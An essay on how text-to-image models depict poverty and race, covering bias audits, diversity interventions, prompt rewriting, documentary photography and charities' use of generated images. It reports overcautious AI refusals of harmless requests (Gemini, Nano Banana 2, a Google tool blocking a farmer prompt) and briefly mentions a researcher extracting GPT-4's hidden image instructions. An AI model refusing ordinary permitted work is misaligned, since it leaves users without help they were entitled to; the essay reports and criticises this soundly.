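In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2 to make the people in its images more diverse. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the new technique applied whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In the company's own tests, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the share of users who said so before the change. OpenAI did not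 explain how the technique worked, and many people suspected that it added words to the user's prompt.

OpenAI said it wanted pictures of people to reflect "the diversity of the world's population". That is another standard, because the world's population has a different makeup from the world's firefighters or its poor. Applied to "a poor person", it would give the same racial mix as for "a person". A critic who thinks poverty is meant to be unconnected with skin colour might welcome that, while an auditor using poverty statistics would call it inaccurate.

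Researchers disagree about how well the change worked. Bianchi and colleagues reported that DALL·E returned a range of skin tones for occupations. But in 2023 *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, compared DALL·E 2 with two versions of Stable Diffusion and found DALL·E 2 the least diverse. In the fifth of American occupations with the most Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce was Black, but only 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into groups of images that the researchers associated with prompts mentioning Black people, compared with 16.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. This may not be a fair test of the change, because the researchers used DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's API and could not tell whether or how OpenAI was changing their prompts.

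If OpenAI was adding words to prompts, it was using a method that often fails when the words contradict a stereotype. Bianchi and colleagues found that adding "white" to "poor person" still gave mostly dark skin, and Dai and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen-Image four years later. For scenes where all three pictures from an open prompt had shown the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of explicit requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for its opposite. The stereotype appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite.

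Dai and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the open prompts to make the pictures less stereotyped. A general instruction to reduce stereotyping made the overall results slightly worse, because the pictures strayed more often from the scene in the prompt. An instruction that named the stereotype the prompt was likely to evoke improved the results, at least according to their main scoring model. Developers can write such an instruction for "a poor person", because researchers have already identified the stereotype, but they cannot list every prompt in advance.

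Google's attempt failed publicly in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced images of dark-skinned people in response to requests for German soldiers of 1943. Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. He said the system had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan still defended the aim, saying that users around the world who ask for football players or someone walking a dog would probably want to see a range of people.

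The Gemini episode doesn't refute the view that the mix is what matters. The images of soldiers were wrong because historical facts largely determine who served in the German army, and the system applied a mix that ignored them. "A poor person" is more like "someone walking a dog", because a range of people fits either prompt. Adding a place and a date narrows that range. Pictures of "a poor tenant farmer in Norway in 1900" should show white faces nearly every time, and a system that diversified every prompt about poverty would get them wrong.

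Excessive caution also persists. Nano Banana 2, a Gemini model, returned no picture for 21.2% of Dai and colleagues' open prompts, and for 44.0% of those about race. One prompt, about Bangladesh's social environment toward women, failed on every attempt. Such gaps complicate audits because a model is scored only on the prompts it answered. Someone who thinks the prompt "a poor person" is acceptable would see an empty result as a fault in the product, but on a literal reading of Bianchi and colleagues' claim, it is the only right answer.

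### Sorting faces that belong to nobody

To find out whether 44 of 100 generated faces are white, someone has to sort them by appearance, because a generated face has no ancestry or self-reported race. Some defenders of Bianchi and colleagues' claim would say that race cannot be read from appearance, but sorting the faces seems to assume that it can. The same objection applies to Bianchi and colleagues, who also described their generated faces in racial terms.

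Bianchi and colleagues anticipated this in the appendix where they deny that anyone can assign a generated face its true race. They ask whether the model itself imposes racial categories on people, and they use the American census categories because these matter so much in American life, not because they are objectively true. Similarly, a historian can count how many people a colonial official assigned to each race without accepting the official's categories.

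This is a good reply for their occupation figures, because those figures rest on the numerical code that Stable Diffusion itself uses. It does not cover "a poor person", where the description is the authors' own. The best defence of that description is that it concerns how the faces would look to American viewers. A face can look Black to most viewers even if it has no race, and that is enough to support a complaint about stereotypes.

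Perceived race is not enough for a comparison with poverty statistics, because the Census Bureau counts how people describe themselves, which can differ from how they look to an auditor. The 28 Hispanic faces in the table are especially difficult to count, because the Census Bureau defines Hispanic people as being of any race, so there is no single Hispanic look for a model to draw or an auditor to recognise. To reach 28, a developer would have to decide what a poor Hispanic person looks like, and so would be correcting a stereotype by making the kind of assumption that Bianchi and colleagues called dangerous.

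Luccioni and colleagues looked for a way to measure diversity without assigning a race or gender to any face. They combined 17 ethnic descriptions with four words for gender to make 68 prompts for a portrait of somebody at work, and generated 2,040 pictures. They converted these into numerical codes and used a program to sort them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. Then they generated portraits for 146 occupations and checked which cluster each one resembled most. They can say only that a picture resembles those the models produced when a prompt asked for a Black woman, not that it shows one.

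The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the occupation portraits. Its defining pictures came mainly from prompts that said "White" or "Caucasian" and either "man" or nothing about gender. Luccioni and colleagues did not test "a poor person", but their method would work well for that prompt. An auditor could generate 100 faces and report how many resembled the pictures for "Black man", without deciding what race any of them was.

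A weakness of the method is that the reference pictures carry the models' own stereotypes. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical headdresses in the pictures of Native Americans. If a model drew a Native American accountant in an ordinary suit, the picture might well land in a different cluster, and the audit would count one fewer Native American. The researchers also returned to racial labels when they compared their results with labour statistics. They combined the clusters in which "Black" was one of the most common ethnic words and compared the total with the share of workers who call themselves Black.

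Wilson and colleagues avoid race by measuring only skin colour. They argue that researchers who treat skin tone as a stand-in for race reinforce the mistaken idea that race is a visible, biological fact. This makes their results easier to defend but harder to compare with official poverty statistics, which sort people by race or country, not skin tone. Skin tone is also hard to judge by eye. When Maurya and colleagues asked their 60 volunteers to rate photographs of real people, the ratings fell into the correct one of three broad bands (light, fair or dark) only 59% of the time.

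Another approach is to leave the judgement to the viewer. *GLEaN* (2026) blends more than 1,000 pictures generated from one prompt into a single portrait, so that the public can see a model's tendency at a glance. Its prompts include "a homeless person" and "a welfare recipient". The results are uncomfortably similar to Galton's composite portraits of criminals. The portrait for "a welfare recipient" is meant as evidence against a model, but anyone who came across it without the explanation would see one typical face for people on welfare.

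### What a balanced set would leave in place

Even if a developer solved all of this and a model reproduced the American racial mix exactly, all 100 people could still have dirty cheeks, torn collars and hopeless expressions. An auditor who only counted races would find nothing wrong, although every picture would present poverty as something that shows in a face. The images would no longer stereotype Black people, but they would stereotype poor people of every race.

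Finer measurements help only a little. In November 2026, Mucher and colleagues audited three recent models, measuring racial mix, skin tones and how alike the faces within each group were. Measuring similarity could expose a developer who filled the Black share with 20 near-copies of one man, but it would not reveal whether 20 different men all looked wretched. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* makes a related criticism of methods for reducing bias, which can change the visible proportions without examining how the model represents a generic person.

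How heavily current models mark people as poor is uncertain. One of Dai and colleagues' scenes is a person counting a few bills at a grocery counter, and the explicit prompts add "poor" or "rich". For socioeconomic contrasts like this one, the two AI models that judged the pictures found that both explicit versions matched their prompts in at most 12% of cases. Either Qwen-Image often failed to draw the difference or the judges failed to see it. Either way, adding "poor" produced few signs that the judges could recognise, even in a scene much wider than a close-up of a face.

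If a developer balanced the races in 100 pictures of "a poor person" and also removed the dirt, the rags and the misery, the faces would serve equally well for "a person". They would insult nobody, but they would not give a user the picture about poverty that they needed.

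## The view that the request is incomplete

Someone who needs a picture about poverty can usually get a better one by specifying the country, period or setting. On this view, "a poor person" leaves out too much, as most short prompts do, and the user or the system should fill in the missing details sensibly.

Hutchinson and colleagues give many examples of ordinary prompts that leave out details. "A wedding" implies at least two people, but weddings look very different around the world. "A boss" does not specify a sex, and a model may well draw a man. "A man counting money in a car" does not specify what the banknotes look like or which side the steering wheel is on. They also discuss words such as "tall", which depend on a comparison that the speaker seldom states and may mean different things in Japan and South Africa. "Poor" is such a word, since a family below Norway's poverty line may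 have more money than most families in Malawi.

If the only problem with "a poor person" is that it leaves details out, the request is no worse in kind than "a boss" or "a wedding". In each case the fault lies in the guess about the missing details, though a bad guess about a poor person's skin colour can do more damage than one about a wedding cake.

### Two ways to answer a vague prompt

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two strategies. The first, "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", aims for a picture that fits every situation the words fit, and no others. A system could blur the background, draw a stick figure or turn the person away from the viewer. The second, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", returns several pictures that together cover the possible readings. Hutchinson and colleagues think the second is usually more practical, because many ambiguities in language have no visual equivalent.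 A single clear picture can't show a man picking up a "bat" that might be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. A system can also combine the strategies, for example by answering "a boss" with a range of faces and a few stick figures.

A stick figure for "a poor person" would leave skin colour, age and sex open, which would remove the racial stereotype that Bianchi and colleagues found. But it could just as well depict a billionaire. To show poverty, the system would have to add something, such as a patched coat or a queue at a food bank, and each addition narrows the picture to one kind of poverty. A photograph of someone from behind has the same problem, and it may still show the person's hair, hands and clothes. It can work if the setting shows poverty, as when someone stands with their back to the viewer in front of an empty fridge, but it can't satisfy a request for "the face of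 a poor person".

With the second strategy, the user might get a pensioner in a cold flat in Glasgow, a farmer in Malawi, a student sharing a room in Manila and a delivery rider in São Paulo. Such a set shows that poverty takes many forms, which one picture can't do, but it still omits most of them. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide which possibilities a set should represent. Each picture also has to show poverty somehow. If all four are close-ups, the user sees four faces that only the prompt connects to poverty.

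Both strategies also require the picture to show whatever the prompt specifies. If someone asks for "eight tall buildings", a viewer should be able to count eight. "A poor person" specifies only that there is one person, who is poor. The strategies give good advice about skin colour, age and country, which the prompt leaves open, but very little about how to show poverty.

### What three systems did in 2022

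*A Friendly Face* tested whether image generators used either strategy. In October 2022, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi gave DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "portrait of a poor person". They used 32 adjectives in opposed pairs, such as poor and wealthy or friendly and unfriendly, from a psychological model of how people judge social groups. They generated 12 pictures per adjective with each system, plus 24 with no adjective. All three researchers rated every picture for gender, skin colour and age.

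DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all tended to depict a "poor" person as a man with darker skin. With no adjective, all three tended towards lighter skin and younger faces, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion produced mostly women. "Poor" was also unusual among the unfavourable words. DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion tended to give people lighter skin for "threatening", for instance, so they did not link every unfavourable word with darker skin. DALL·E 2 showed the pattern for "poor" even though OpenAI had begun to diversify its pictures of people three months earlier.

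The researchers call their results preliminary. They had only 36 pictures of "a poor person", and they agreed only moderately on skin colour, partly because the lighting varied. But the pattern matches what Bianchi and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion, and it also appeared in two other systems.

The systems rarely left a trait unspecified. The table gives the share of pictures, across all the adjectives, in which at least one of the three raters found no visible clue to the trait.

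| System | Gender | Skin colour | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Midjourney | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Stable Diffusion | 6% | 1% | 11% |

In these few pictures the person faced away, had an object in front of their face, was blurred or had skin of an unnatural colour such as purple. The figures are low partly because of how the experiment was designed. The researchers asked for portraits because they wanted to see faces, added the name of a colour film to get photographic results from two of the systems, and reran DALL·E 2 when it returned a drawing. They point out that looser prompts would probably have produced more open pictures.

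### Rewriting the prompt

Current image generators often add missing details to the prompt before drawing anything. OpenAI tells developers that when they use its image tool, a language model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance". Its documentation gives the example of a prompt for a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The prompt doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf. The revised version gives it to the otter, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm and heartwarming.

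These additions are harmless for an otter. If a language model expanded "a poor person" in the same way, it might add an age, a sex, clothes and an expression, and any stereotype in those words could reach the picture. One advantage of rewriting is that developers who use OpenAI's tool can read the additions in the revised prompt. The older models filled the gaps without producing any text a user could check.

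In some versions, developers told the language model what to add. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes instructions that the researcher Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. They told the model to specify the gender and ancestry of people in pictures, and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability". A month later, the rule was no longer in the instructions. In January 2024 a developer complained that OpenAI's system had rewritten a request about a girl called Kate making pizza with friends to list the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern. The developer asked whether the ethnicities could stay unspecified, which was possible in the text of the request but not in a photographic picture.

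In March 2025 OpenAI described a more flexible aim for its 4o image generator. The model should fill in details to suit the context, with "a relevant range of possibilities" instead of only the most common kind of person, and eventually take the user's location into account. That would partly settle whose poverty to show, since a teacher in Nairobi and a teacher in Ohio could get different pictures from the same words. In OpenAI's tests, prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor" produced people of more than one race 85% of the time over 20 attempts, compared with 52% for the older DALL·E 3. About two-thirds of the people were white, down from 90%. OpenAI did not break the figures down by prompt, so they do not show how the model handled words about money. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers tests for unsafe content and dangerous capabilities but has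 no figures on who appears when a prompt is vague.

In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) examined whether the language models that interpret prompts make stereotypes worse. They tested eight recent open image models, four of which use a language model this way. They began with prompts like "a botanist" and made them more detailed in stages, first adding a trait ("an Asian botanist"), then an activity, and finally using long descriptions written by a language model. Another AI model judged the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in the pictures, ignoring any trait the prompt had specified. The four systems with language models produced more skewed sets of people than the other four, and the skew increased as the prompts became more detailed. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

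This result counts against the view that a fuller prompt is always the remedy, because specifying one detail can bring in stereotypes about the others. But Park and colleagues tested occupations rather than poverty, and they measured skew as distance from equal shares of every group, so a long description that reasonably implied an older person would also score as skewed.

Park and colleagues trace part of the skew to the standing instructions that developers give the language model, which they found strongly affect the numerical code that guides the picture. But removing those instructions changed the pictures only a little. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1, Qwen-Image, one of the models, scored 0.859 on the simplest prompts with the instructions and 0.845 without them. A fixed instruction to be fair raised the score to 0.880. The score fell to about 0.80 when the language model first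 identified the stereotypes a prompt was likely to evoke, then wrote new instructions that kept what the user had specified and varied the rest. For "a poor person", such a system might vary the skin colour and age and keep the poverty, but it would still have to find a way to show that the person is poor.

### Asking the user

A human illustrator given the request "a poor person" would probably ask what the picture was for. Researchers have built assistants that do something similar. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes one that lists the ambiguous parts of a prompt along with questions for the user, and has a setting for how much it may fill in by itself. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system that asks visual questions between drafts. Its 64 test users mostly chose among the options it offered, and edited the written requirements in only 13% of their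 interactions. Visual options would have a drawback for "a poor person", because the system would have to offer several guesses at what poverty looks like before the user had said anything more.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a language model to ask better questions. They took long descriptions of photographs, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model then questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. When it could not ask questions, it recovered only 14%, about the same as before training, so the improvement came from its questions.

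The researchers then had 76 people try to reproduce photographs by writing a prompt and answering the assistant's questions for as long as they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the untrained one, and the trained assistant's final pictures improved more over their first attempts. The improvement was small on the researchers' measure of similarity, and a round still took more than seven minutes on average, a long time to spend on one illustration.

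Pranav M R and colleagues argue that the value of a question depends on what the picture is for. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, the assistant should ask about the table before the food. For "a poor person", the assistant could usefully ask about the purpose, the place and the period. "What colour is the person's skin?" would be a bad first question, because many users would answer it from the same stereotype the model had learned. The picture would come out much the same, but the user would now be responsible for it.

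The experiment also showed people the finished photograph, an advantage that ordinary users often lack. Someone who types "a poor person" may have no particular picture in mind, and may realise what they want only after seeing a picture that is wrong. Products that let users revise a picture over several turns, as OpenAI's do, help with this, but the system still has to choose what the first picture shows.

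### A face with more detail

"A poor person in a 1930s Oklahoma farmhouse" is a much better prompt than "a poor person". The place and date determine much about the clothes, the furniture and the land outside the window, and these can show hardship without relying on the person's features. The same method fails with "the face of a poor person". Adding that she is 50, with grey hair and brown eyes, makes the face more specific but doesn't show that she is poor. If the user adds bad teeth and a hopeless expression, she will look poor to viewers who associate those things with poverty, whether or not they are right to.

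This is a serious difficulty for the view that the request is incomplete, because more words could complete an incomplete request. "A wedding" becomes clear once the user names a country and a religion. But in an image of only a face, no detail the user adds will show that the person is poor. Missing details are not the main problem, since "poor" is one of the few things the prompt does specify.

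Defenders of the view can reply that the user probably wanted a scene. A close-up can't show that someone is tall either, and the natural solution is a wider shot that includes a doorway. Researchers chose close-ups for their own purposes, as Fraser and colleagues did because they needed to judge skin colour and age. A teacher who types "a poor person" for a lesson on the Great Depression has not asked for a close-up, and a model that returns one has filled in another missing detail badly. Hutchinson and colleagues list the frame and the camera angle among the details that prompts usually leave out.

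The reply works better for "a poor person" than for "the face of a poor person", which was Bianchi and colleagues' example. Even that request can be reasonable if the user needs an ordinary face. A novelist might want a portrait of a character whose poverty the book describes. Any face that suits the character will do, because readers learn from the text that she is poor.

That leaves the user who wants a face alone to look poor, without a setting or text. Asking this user questions or rewriting the request can't help, because they have already said exactly what they want. A model can satisfy the request only by drawing what viewers expect a poor person's face to look like.

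## The view that poverty can and should be shown

Documentary photographers have usually shown poverty through people's surroundings, not their faces alone. In the late 1880s Jacob Riis, a newspaper reporter, used flash powder to photograph New York's tenements and show how many lodgers slept in a single room. Lewis Hine, who photographed working children for the National Child Labor Committee from 1908, often posed them beside the machines they tended to show how small they were. Both men wanted new laws and believed that comfortable people put up with such conditions partly because they never saw them.

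People who defend this tradition can agree that nobody can tell from a face whether someone is poor. They think a picture can still show poverty, and that a rule against showing it would harm poor people by hiding them.

### Conditions that a camera can record

Some definitions of poverty include visible conditions. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with researchers at Oxford, uses ten indicators instead of income. They include whether the floor is bare earth, whether the family cooks on wood or dung, whether the home has electricity and whether anyone is undernourished. A household counts as poor if its deprivations add up to at least a third of the total score. A photographer could record several of these deprivations in one room, although no picture could show that nobody in the family finished primary school.

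This answers Bianchi and colleagues better than pointing out that poor people often wear old clothes, because an earth floor counts towards being poor under the index and is not just a sign of it. The reply works less well in rich countries, which the index does not cover. For example, a woman in Glasgow who can't afford to turn on her heating may live in a flat that looks just like her better-off neighbour's.

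Some people who work with charities think that caution about pictures has gone too far. In *Safeguarding and the responsibility to bear witness*, Moysey (2026) argues that rules meant to protect people have made some emergency appeals so mild that the scale of a crisis is hard to see. She writes that some charities even hold back stories that people in the crisis have chosen to share, which she considers paternalistic. Moysey works for Blue State, whose research on fundraising the article promotes. Her evidence, a series of conversations with fundraising and content staff, shows that some of them are frustrated, but not that franker pictures would raise more money. She suggests giving the people pictured more control over what a charity publishes, and doesn't want a return to the pictures of the past.

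### Harm by omission

Ferreira (2025) points out in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* that image generators can harm a group by leaving it out as well as by showing it in a bad light. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write 80 short scenes about pastors, judges, rappers and poets, without any demographic details, and then had DALL·E 3 illustrate them. All 40 of the pastors and judges were white men. Other people appeared mostly as onlookers, and 17 of the 20 pictures of pastors had a woman in the background.

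Poor people may be missing from ordinary scenes in the same way. If a model shows every family at breakfast in a fitted kitchen, poor families will appear only when a user asks for poverty, and blocking "a poor person" would then remove them altogether. Ferreira tested race and gender, not wealth, so this is a guess. Even if it is right, the natural remedy is to include poor people unprompted in pictures of breakfasts, weddings and football matches, which someone who objects to the prompt "a poor person" could support.

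Developers can also cause omissions by trying to make pictures safe or attractive. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated 5,984 images from prompts about people's looks and asked women and non-binary social media users to rate 1,200 of them. The raters judged that 86.5% showed lighter skin and 74% showed younger people. Prompts with unflattering details, such as "a wide nose", tended to produce more sexualised pictures. Dinkar and colleagues partly blame negative prompting, or listing things for a model to avoid, and warn that enforcing "safe" results may erase less conventional features. If a developer told a model to avoid dirt and tired faces, its farm workers would look unrealistically clean and rested.

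Some systems return no image. In *Nano Banana Pro in Flow*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a user complained that a Google image tool had blocked "Farmer in a wheat field" but allowed a red apple. One complaint is weak evidence, and the tool also blocked "Couple portrait", so the filter probably wasn't reacting to farm work. Dai and colleagues give better evidence that current systems refuse harmless requests, since Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for many of their open prompts. If a system refused every prompt about hardship, a teacher couldn't use it to illustrate a lesson on hunger.

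Yet pictures of visible hardship leave people out too. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 for 100 photos each of "a person with a disability", and then for people who were blind, deaf or had a mobility impairment. The general pictures looked most like the ones of mobility impairment. They did not test chronic illness, because it has no clear visual sign. Poverty can also lack a clear visual sign. If pictures of poverty show only earth floors and food queues, they leave out people like the cleaner whose rent has just gone up.

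### "Migrant Mother"

In March 1936 the photographer Dorothea Lange stopped at a camp of pea pickers near Nipomo, California. She was documenting rural poverty for the Resettlement Administration, a federal agency that wanted public support for its relief work. Freezing rain had ruined the crop, so the pickers had no wages. Lange took several photographs of a woman and her children in a makeshift tent. In the most famous one, now known as "Migrant Mother", the woman looks past the camera with one hand at her cheek. Two children hide their faces against her shoulders, and a baby lies in her lap.

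The *San Francisco News* published pictures from the camp within days, and the federal government sent about 20,000 pounds of food. This is a strong example for defenders of documentary photography. But the food came too late for the woman in the picture, because she and her family had already moved on.

Lange did not ask the woman's name, and the public learned it only in 1978, when a reporter from the *Modesto Bee* found Florence Owens Thompson living in Modesto, California. Thompson was a 32-year-old farm worker and mother of seven when Lange met her. She was born in Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma, to a family that identified as Cherokee, and she first moved to California in the 1920s, before the dust storms of the 1930s. For four decades most viewers took her for white, and for one of the farmers whom those storms had driven west.

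Thompson said she wished Lange had never taken the picture and complained, "I can't get a penny out of it." By her account, Lange had promised not to sell the photographs and to send her a copy, but never sent one. Lange earned no royalties either, because she had taken the picture for the government. Thompson's daughter Katherine McIntosh, who is also in the photograph, later said the family had been ashamed of it. Their feelings changed somewhat in 1983, when Thompson fell seriously ill and her children appealed for help with the medical bills. Strangers sent more than $30,000, many with letters about what the picture had meant to them, and her son Troy Owens said the letters gave the family a sense of pride.

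### How a generated woman differs from Thompson

A current image model could probably produce a convincing woman in a tent with a torn sleeve and a hand at her cheek, but no reporter could find her 42 years later. Viewers who assumed Thompson was white were mistaken about a real woman, and she could correct them. Lange reported that the family had just sold the tyres from their car to buy food. Troy Owens said this could not be true, because their only tyres were on the car when they drove away. He thought Lange had confused them with another family. Nobody could correct such a story about a generated woman, because there is no fact about what she sold.

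Lange's photographs were also evidence that people in a particular camp were hungry, so officials knew where to send food. A generated picture of hungry people in a camp can illustrate an appeal, but it isn't evidence that the camp exists.

Bianchi and colleagues' word "immutable" is more useful for comparing Lange's photograph with a generated image than it was in their own argument. The photograph has a place and a date, so it presents poverty as something that was happening to Thompson in March 1936. After the Second World War, Thompson married a hospital administrator and lived much more securely. The photograph is still accurate because it never implied that she would always be poor. A prompt for "a poor person" specifies nothing about the person except poverty, so the person generated has no life outside the image in which they might stop being poor.

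Documentary photography was often less respectful than these differences may suggest. For 42 years the public knew Thompson only as a type, and the title "Migrant Mother" encouraged this. Roy Stryker, who ran the agency's photography project, sent his photographers "shooting scripts" that listed the kinds of scenes he wanted. In *On Photography* (1977), the critic Susan Sontag complained that the photographers would take dozens of pictures of a sharecropper until his expression matched their own ideas about poverty.

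Arsenii Alenichev, who studies the pictures used in global health, has made a similar point about aid photography. A popular proposal is that charities should publish the prompts behind their generated pictures. *Artificial intelligence, real racism* reports that Alenichev, who described himself as playing devil's advocate, asked whether charities should then also publish the briefs they send to human photographers, who have reproduced the same scenes of suffering for decades. Image models learned from pictures like these, many of which were commissioned.

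### Black doctors and white children

Aid campaigns had long shown white doctors caring for suffering Black children. In the best-known test of whether an image generator could show something else, Alenichev, with Patricia Kingori and Koen Peeters Grietens, tried to reverse the races using Midjourney 5.1. Their prompts included "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". They described the test in *The Lancet Global Health* in August 2023.

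Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs treating white* (2023) reports that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors or suffering white children, but not both together. In more than 350 pictures, the children were always Black, and Alenichev estimated that the doctors were white in 22. When the researchers asked for traditional African healers helping white children, 25 of the 152 pictures showed white men in beads and bold prints, and only one showed a Black healer with a white child, who was shirtless and wearing several beaded necklaces. Requests for patients receiving HIV care produced 148 Black patients and two white ones.

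Alenichev cautioned that this was not a rigorous study. The researchers kept changing their wording to see what would work, and they used only one model, which is now very old. But others had similar trouble. In *Generative AI can not generate its way out of prejudice*, Axbom repeated the test with a free version of Stable Diffusion. The prompt "Black African doctor and white European child" finally produced a white child, but the child was dressed as a doctor, and adding the word "sick" brought back a Black child. A reader then got the intended picture from Adobe Firefly by asking for a "blonde European child" in a hospital. So at least one system could produce the scene, though users had to find the right words.

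The results complicate the argument that image models should show poverty so that poor people remain visible. Many white children are poor and sick, but Midjourney would not draw them with a Black doctor. The same article reports that when Malik Afegbua, a Nigerian filmmaker, asked Midjourney for an elegant African man on a fashion runway, he got "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people". He got what he wanted only after supplying about 40 pictures of his own, including some of his parents. Such a model leaves out poor white people and well-dressed Africans, and shows poor Africans to users who did not ask for them.

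### Poverty pictures for sale

Charities and stock agencies have since come to use generated pictures of poverty regularly. *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies* (Down, 2025), an investigation for *The Guardian*, reports that by October 2025 Alenichev had collected more than 100 such images from social media campaigns against hunger and sexual violence. "Poverty porn" is a hostile name for pictures that exploit suffering to attract attention or donations. Alenichev described cracked earth and children with empty plates as a "visual grammar of poverty", and called the new pictures "poverty porn 2.0".

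Down found dozens of similar pictures on the stock sites Adobe Stock and Freepik. Adobe was selling licences to one, captioned "Asian children swim in a river full of waste", for about £60. Freepik's chief executive, Joaquín Abela, said the responsibility lay with the people who used such pictures. His company had tried to diversify its pictures of lawyers and chief executives, but he compared changing what customers want to drying the ocean. Benest (2025), in *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, acknowledges that the sites label these pictures as AI-generated. He finds this more alarming, because it means customers know the pictures are fake and buy them anyway.

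In March 2026 researchers at the University of East Anglia published *Artificial Authenticity*, a study of 171 generated images from 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many of them of children. Nearly 70% of all the images imitated photographs. Of the more than 400 public comments on the campaigns that the researchers read, 141 were about the ethics or authenticity of AI, 122 were about the quality of the pictures, and only 80 discussed the cause.

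That last result weakens the claim that generated pictures make poverty visible. The defenders' case depends on viewers noticing the hunger, but most of these commenters discussed the software. People who write comments are not typical viewers, however, and someone moved by a picture may have donated without commenting.

Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) also reports the study's finding that charities used AI to recreate harmful tropes about poverty and race rather than challenge them. The charities could have generated a family of any race in any home. Many chose a barefoot child on cracked earth instead, and the models are not entirely to blame, because a member of staff approved each picture.

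### What the codes require

The Code of Conduct on Images and Messages, which the European network CONCORD adopted in 2006, asks development charities to represent situations truthfully, avoid stereotypes and sensational pictures, get permission from the people they show, and find out whether those people want to be named. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many global charities refrain from poverty porn imagery to raise money* reports that smiling children have become much more common in fundraising material, as charities such as Oxfam and Christian Aid try to use more "ethical" pictures.

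The CONCORD code predates image generators. Its rules on truth and stereotypes are easy to apply to a generated picture, but its rule on permission is not, because there is nobody to ask. Health Action International's *Poverty porn and AI* accuses some organisations of treating this as a loophole to return to the kinds of pictures they had given up.

Some newer guidance covers generated pictures. In December 2025 Britain's Fundraising Regulator advised charities to publish a policy on their use of AI, especially if donors could mistake generated content for real people or situations. Civil Society's *Regulator urges charities to publish AI fundraising policies amid bad actor fears* adds that the guidance accompanies an updated fundraising code and warns against prejudicial content. The code relies on general principles. In *Putting public trust at the heart of AI in fundraising*, Winyard,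 the regulator's director of policy, says that fundraising must be legal, open, honest and respectful even if it uses a technology that the code never mentions. Each charity must therefore decide whether a generated picture of a child on cracked earth is respectful. Plan International's guidance goes further and has since 2025 advised staff not to use AI to depict individual children.

Many charity workers do not know the rules on disclosing generated pictures. *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone* (Bracegirdle, 2026) reports a survey of 116 people, of whom 94% were unclear about their duty to disclose. More than half of those who used generated pictures did not label them. Researchers at the University of East Anglia, however, found labels on 85% of the images they collected. Both findings may be right, because researchers can find a labelled picture much more easily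 than one that passes for a photograph.

### The defence that no real person is at stake

Charities have offered a serious reason for using generated people, which is to protect real ones. In 2023, Plan International's Dutch branch generated a girl with a black eye and a pregnant teenager for a video about child marriage, to protect "the privacy and dignity of real girls". The World Health Organization used Midjourney to make a picture of a Black child in dirty clothes with the words "When you smoke, I starve". It said it did not want to expose real children to tobacco products or stigmatise them by linking them with starvation. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that Amnesty International said it used generated pictures of police violence in Colombia to avoid exposing real protesters. Amnesty withdrew the pictures after a backlash.

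Thompson's experience supports this defence. If Lange could have generated an image of a pea picker instead, Thompson would not have spent her later life angry about a photograph that earned her nothing, and her children would not have been ashamed of it. A girl photographed with a black eye would risk more, since her husband or his family might recognise her.

But a charity can protect a girl's identity without generating an image of anyone. It can photograph her from behind, use a drawing or hire an actor. Protecting her identity is therefore a good reason not to show her face, but a weaker reason to replace it with a realistic invented one. The main remaining advantages of generated images are speed and cost, and *The elephant in the room* (Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues, 2024) also lists these among their attractions. A photo shoot can cost thousands of dollars and take days to arrange,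 while a generated picture takes minutes and needs no consent forms.

Bracegirdle makes a different objection, that replacing a real person with a generated one "does not protect them", because the replacement is a composite of decades of possibly biased pictures. This seems wrong about privacy, since a girl whose face never appears is harder to identify. The objection is stronger when applied to other people, because the World Health Organization's picture still linked starvation with the many real children who resemble the invented one. Bracegirdle runs a company that makes films for charities, so she has a commercial interest in real footage, but that doesn't affect the argument.

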